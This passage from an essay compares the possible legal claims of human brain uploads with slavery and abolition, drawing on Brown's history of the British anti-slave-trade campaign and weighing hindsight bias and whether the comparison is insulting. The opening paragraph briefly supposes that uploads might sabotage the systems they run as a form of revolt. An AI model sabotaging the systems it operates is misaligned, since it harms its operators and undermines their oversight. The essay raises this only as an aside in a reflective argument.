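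Uploads have no backcountry to flee to, and an owner could end a revolt by cutting the power. They might still be able to sabotage the systems they ran, and Hanson lists sabotage as one reason slavery is poorly suited to complex work. But a company would probably respond by restoring an earlier copy.

Uploads would therefore depend heavily on free people to campaign for them. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown explains how hard it is to start such a campaign. Many eighteenth-century Britons were horrified by the slave trade but did nothing about it, much as people today may think eating animals is cruel but still do it. In the 1770s Britain and its rebellious American colonies began blaming each other for slavery, which turned private discomfort into a political issue. British campaigners formed a society against the slave trade in 1787 and won a ban in 1807.

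Brown thinks almost all of these campaigners also had other purposes. Thomas Clarkson, their most important organizer in England, was in his early twenties and wanted to make a name for himself. Brown does not think such motives made the campaigners insincere. He adds that none of them really asked enslaved people what they wanted, and that most expected freed people to go on working much as before. Allies of uploads could easily make the same mistake by assuming, for example, that every upload would want to keep running.

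Uploads might have an advantage that enslaved people lacked, because many future legislators might expect to become uploads, whereas few members of Parliament in 1807 expected to end up as slaves in Jamaica. Lawmakers have no such reason to care about other kinds of AI. Muzyka joked that anyone rich enough to be uploaded could also afford a squad of lawyers. But wealthy people might secure rights only for uploads who had paid for their own scans, leaving the claims handler's upload unprotected.

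Legal arguments may also matter even when they fail in court. For centuries, defenders of slavery had said that slaves were captured in just wars and mercifully spared. By the late eighteenth century, critics had made this claim look ridiculous, which Brown thinks made a difference. The claim that an upload's owner merely holds a file could similarly lose respectability before any judge rejected it.

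### Hindsight and the chance of abolition

Anyone who cites Somerset, Dred Scott, peonage and coolie labor as precedents already knows that the people seeking protection deserved it. A list of claims that later generations accepted will always make the next claim seem deserving too. A fairer list would include the cases brought on behalf of elephants and orcas, all of which have failed so far, and groups whose appeals nobody recorded.

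Supporters of the comparison can reply that they are studying how institutions behave, and that two of the four episodes include long stretches of failure. This is a reason to study the cases, but not to predict that uploads will eventually win because these claimants did.

Brown's view of abolition makes such a prediction even harder to defend. He told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were "very unlikely", but stressed that nobody can prove or disprove this. In *Making Sense of Moral Change* he was more cautious, saying that abolition was not inevitable but not calling it improbable. He gives the same evidence in both interviews. The campaign against the slave trade began when the trade was flourishing. He knows of no slaveholding society that gave up slavery because it had had enough of it, and he thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century despite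 industrial machinery.

Brown goes further, saying that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. That seems too strong, since Haiti's people had freed themselves before Britain banned even its slave trade. But British pressure clearly mattered a great deal, so for forecasting, the four episodes are closer to one case than to four. American lawyers cited Somerset for decades, the Peonage Act enforced the amendment that ended slavery, and planters turned to Indian workers because Britain was freeing their slaves.

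If that one case could easily have turned out differently, there is no trend toward freedom that could extend to uploads. Slavery existed for thousands of years before anyone organized to abolish it everywhere. Brown himself says that historians' skill is in looking back, and that the course of events can depend on whether one man dies of smallpox as a child.

### Whether the comparison is insulting

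Many people will object to comparing enslaved people with software, as New York's chief judge objected to comparing them with an elephant. Slave law treated people as things, and comparing them with things again can seem to repeat the offense. It can also mean using their suffering to make an argument about something else.

Defenders of the comparison usually say that it concerns what owners and courts did and implies nothing about the worth of the people they did it to. This defense is correct but incomplete, because the comparison becomes insulting if it suggests that doubts about Black people's humanity were once as reasonable as doubts about uploads are now. Scientists have real grounds for uncertainty about uploads, but slaveholders had no grounds for doubting the humanity of people whom their own criminal laws held responsible for their actions.

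Carelessness with the facts can also cause offense. In his review, Hanson called stories about sex between owners and slaves "overrated" because white men had fathered only 1 to 2 percent of slave babies. Hansen answered that nobody knows the true figure. When Black interviewers questioned former slaves, as many as 10 percent said their fathers were white. He added that even 1 or 2 percent could mean a fairly large share of owners had fathered an enslaved child. Someone who studies this history only to answer a question about the future can easily treat crimes against real people as a minor statistic.

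The objection is strongest when the claimant is a program that no one has any reason to think conscious. It is weaker when the claimant is an upload, which might have a family history of its own. If the claims handler's great-great-grandmother was enslaved in Virginia, the upload would remember hearing about her and might make the comparison itself.
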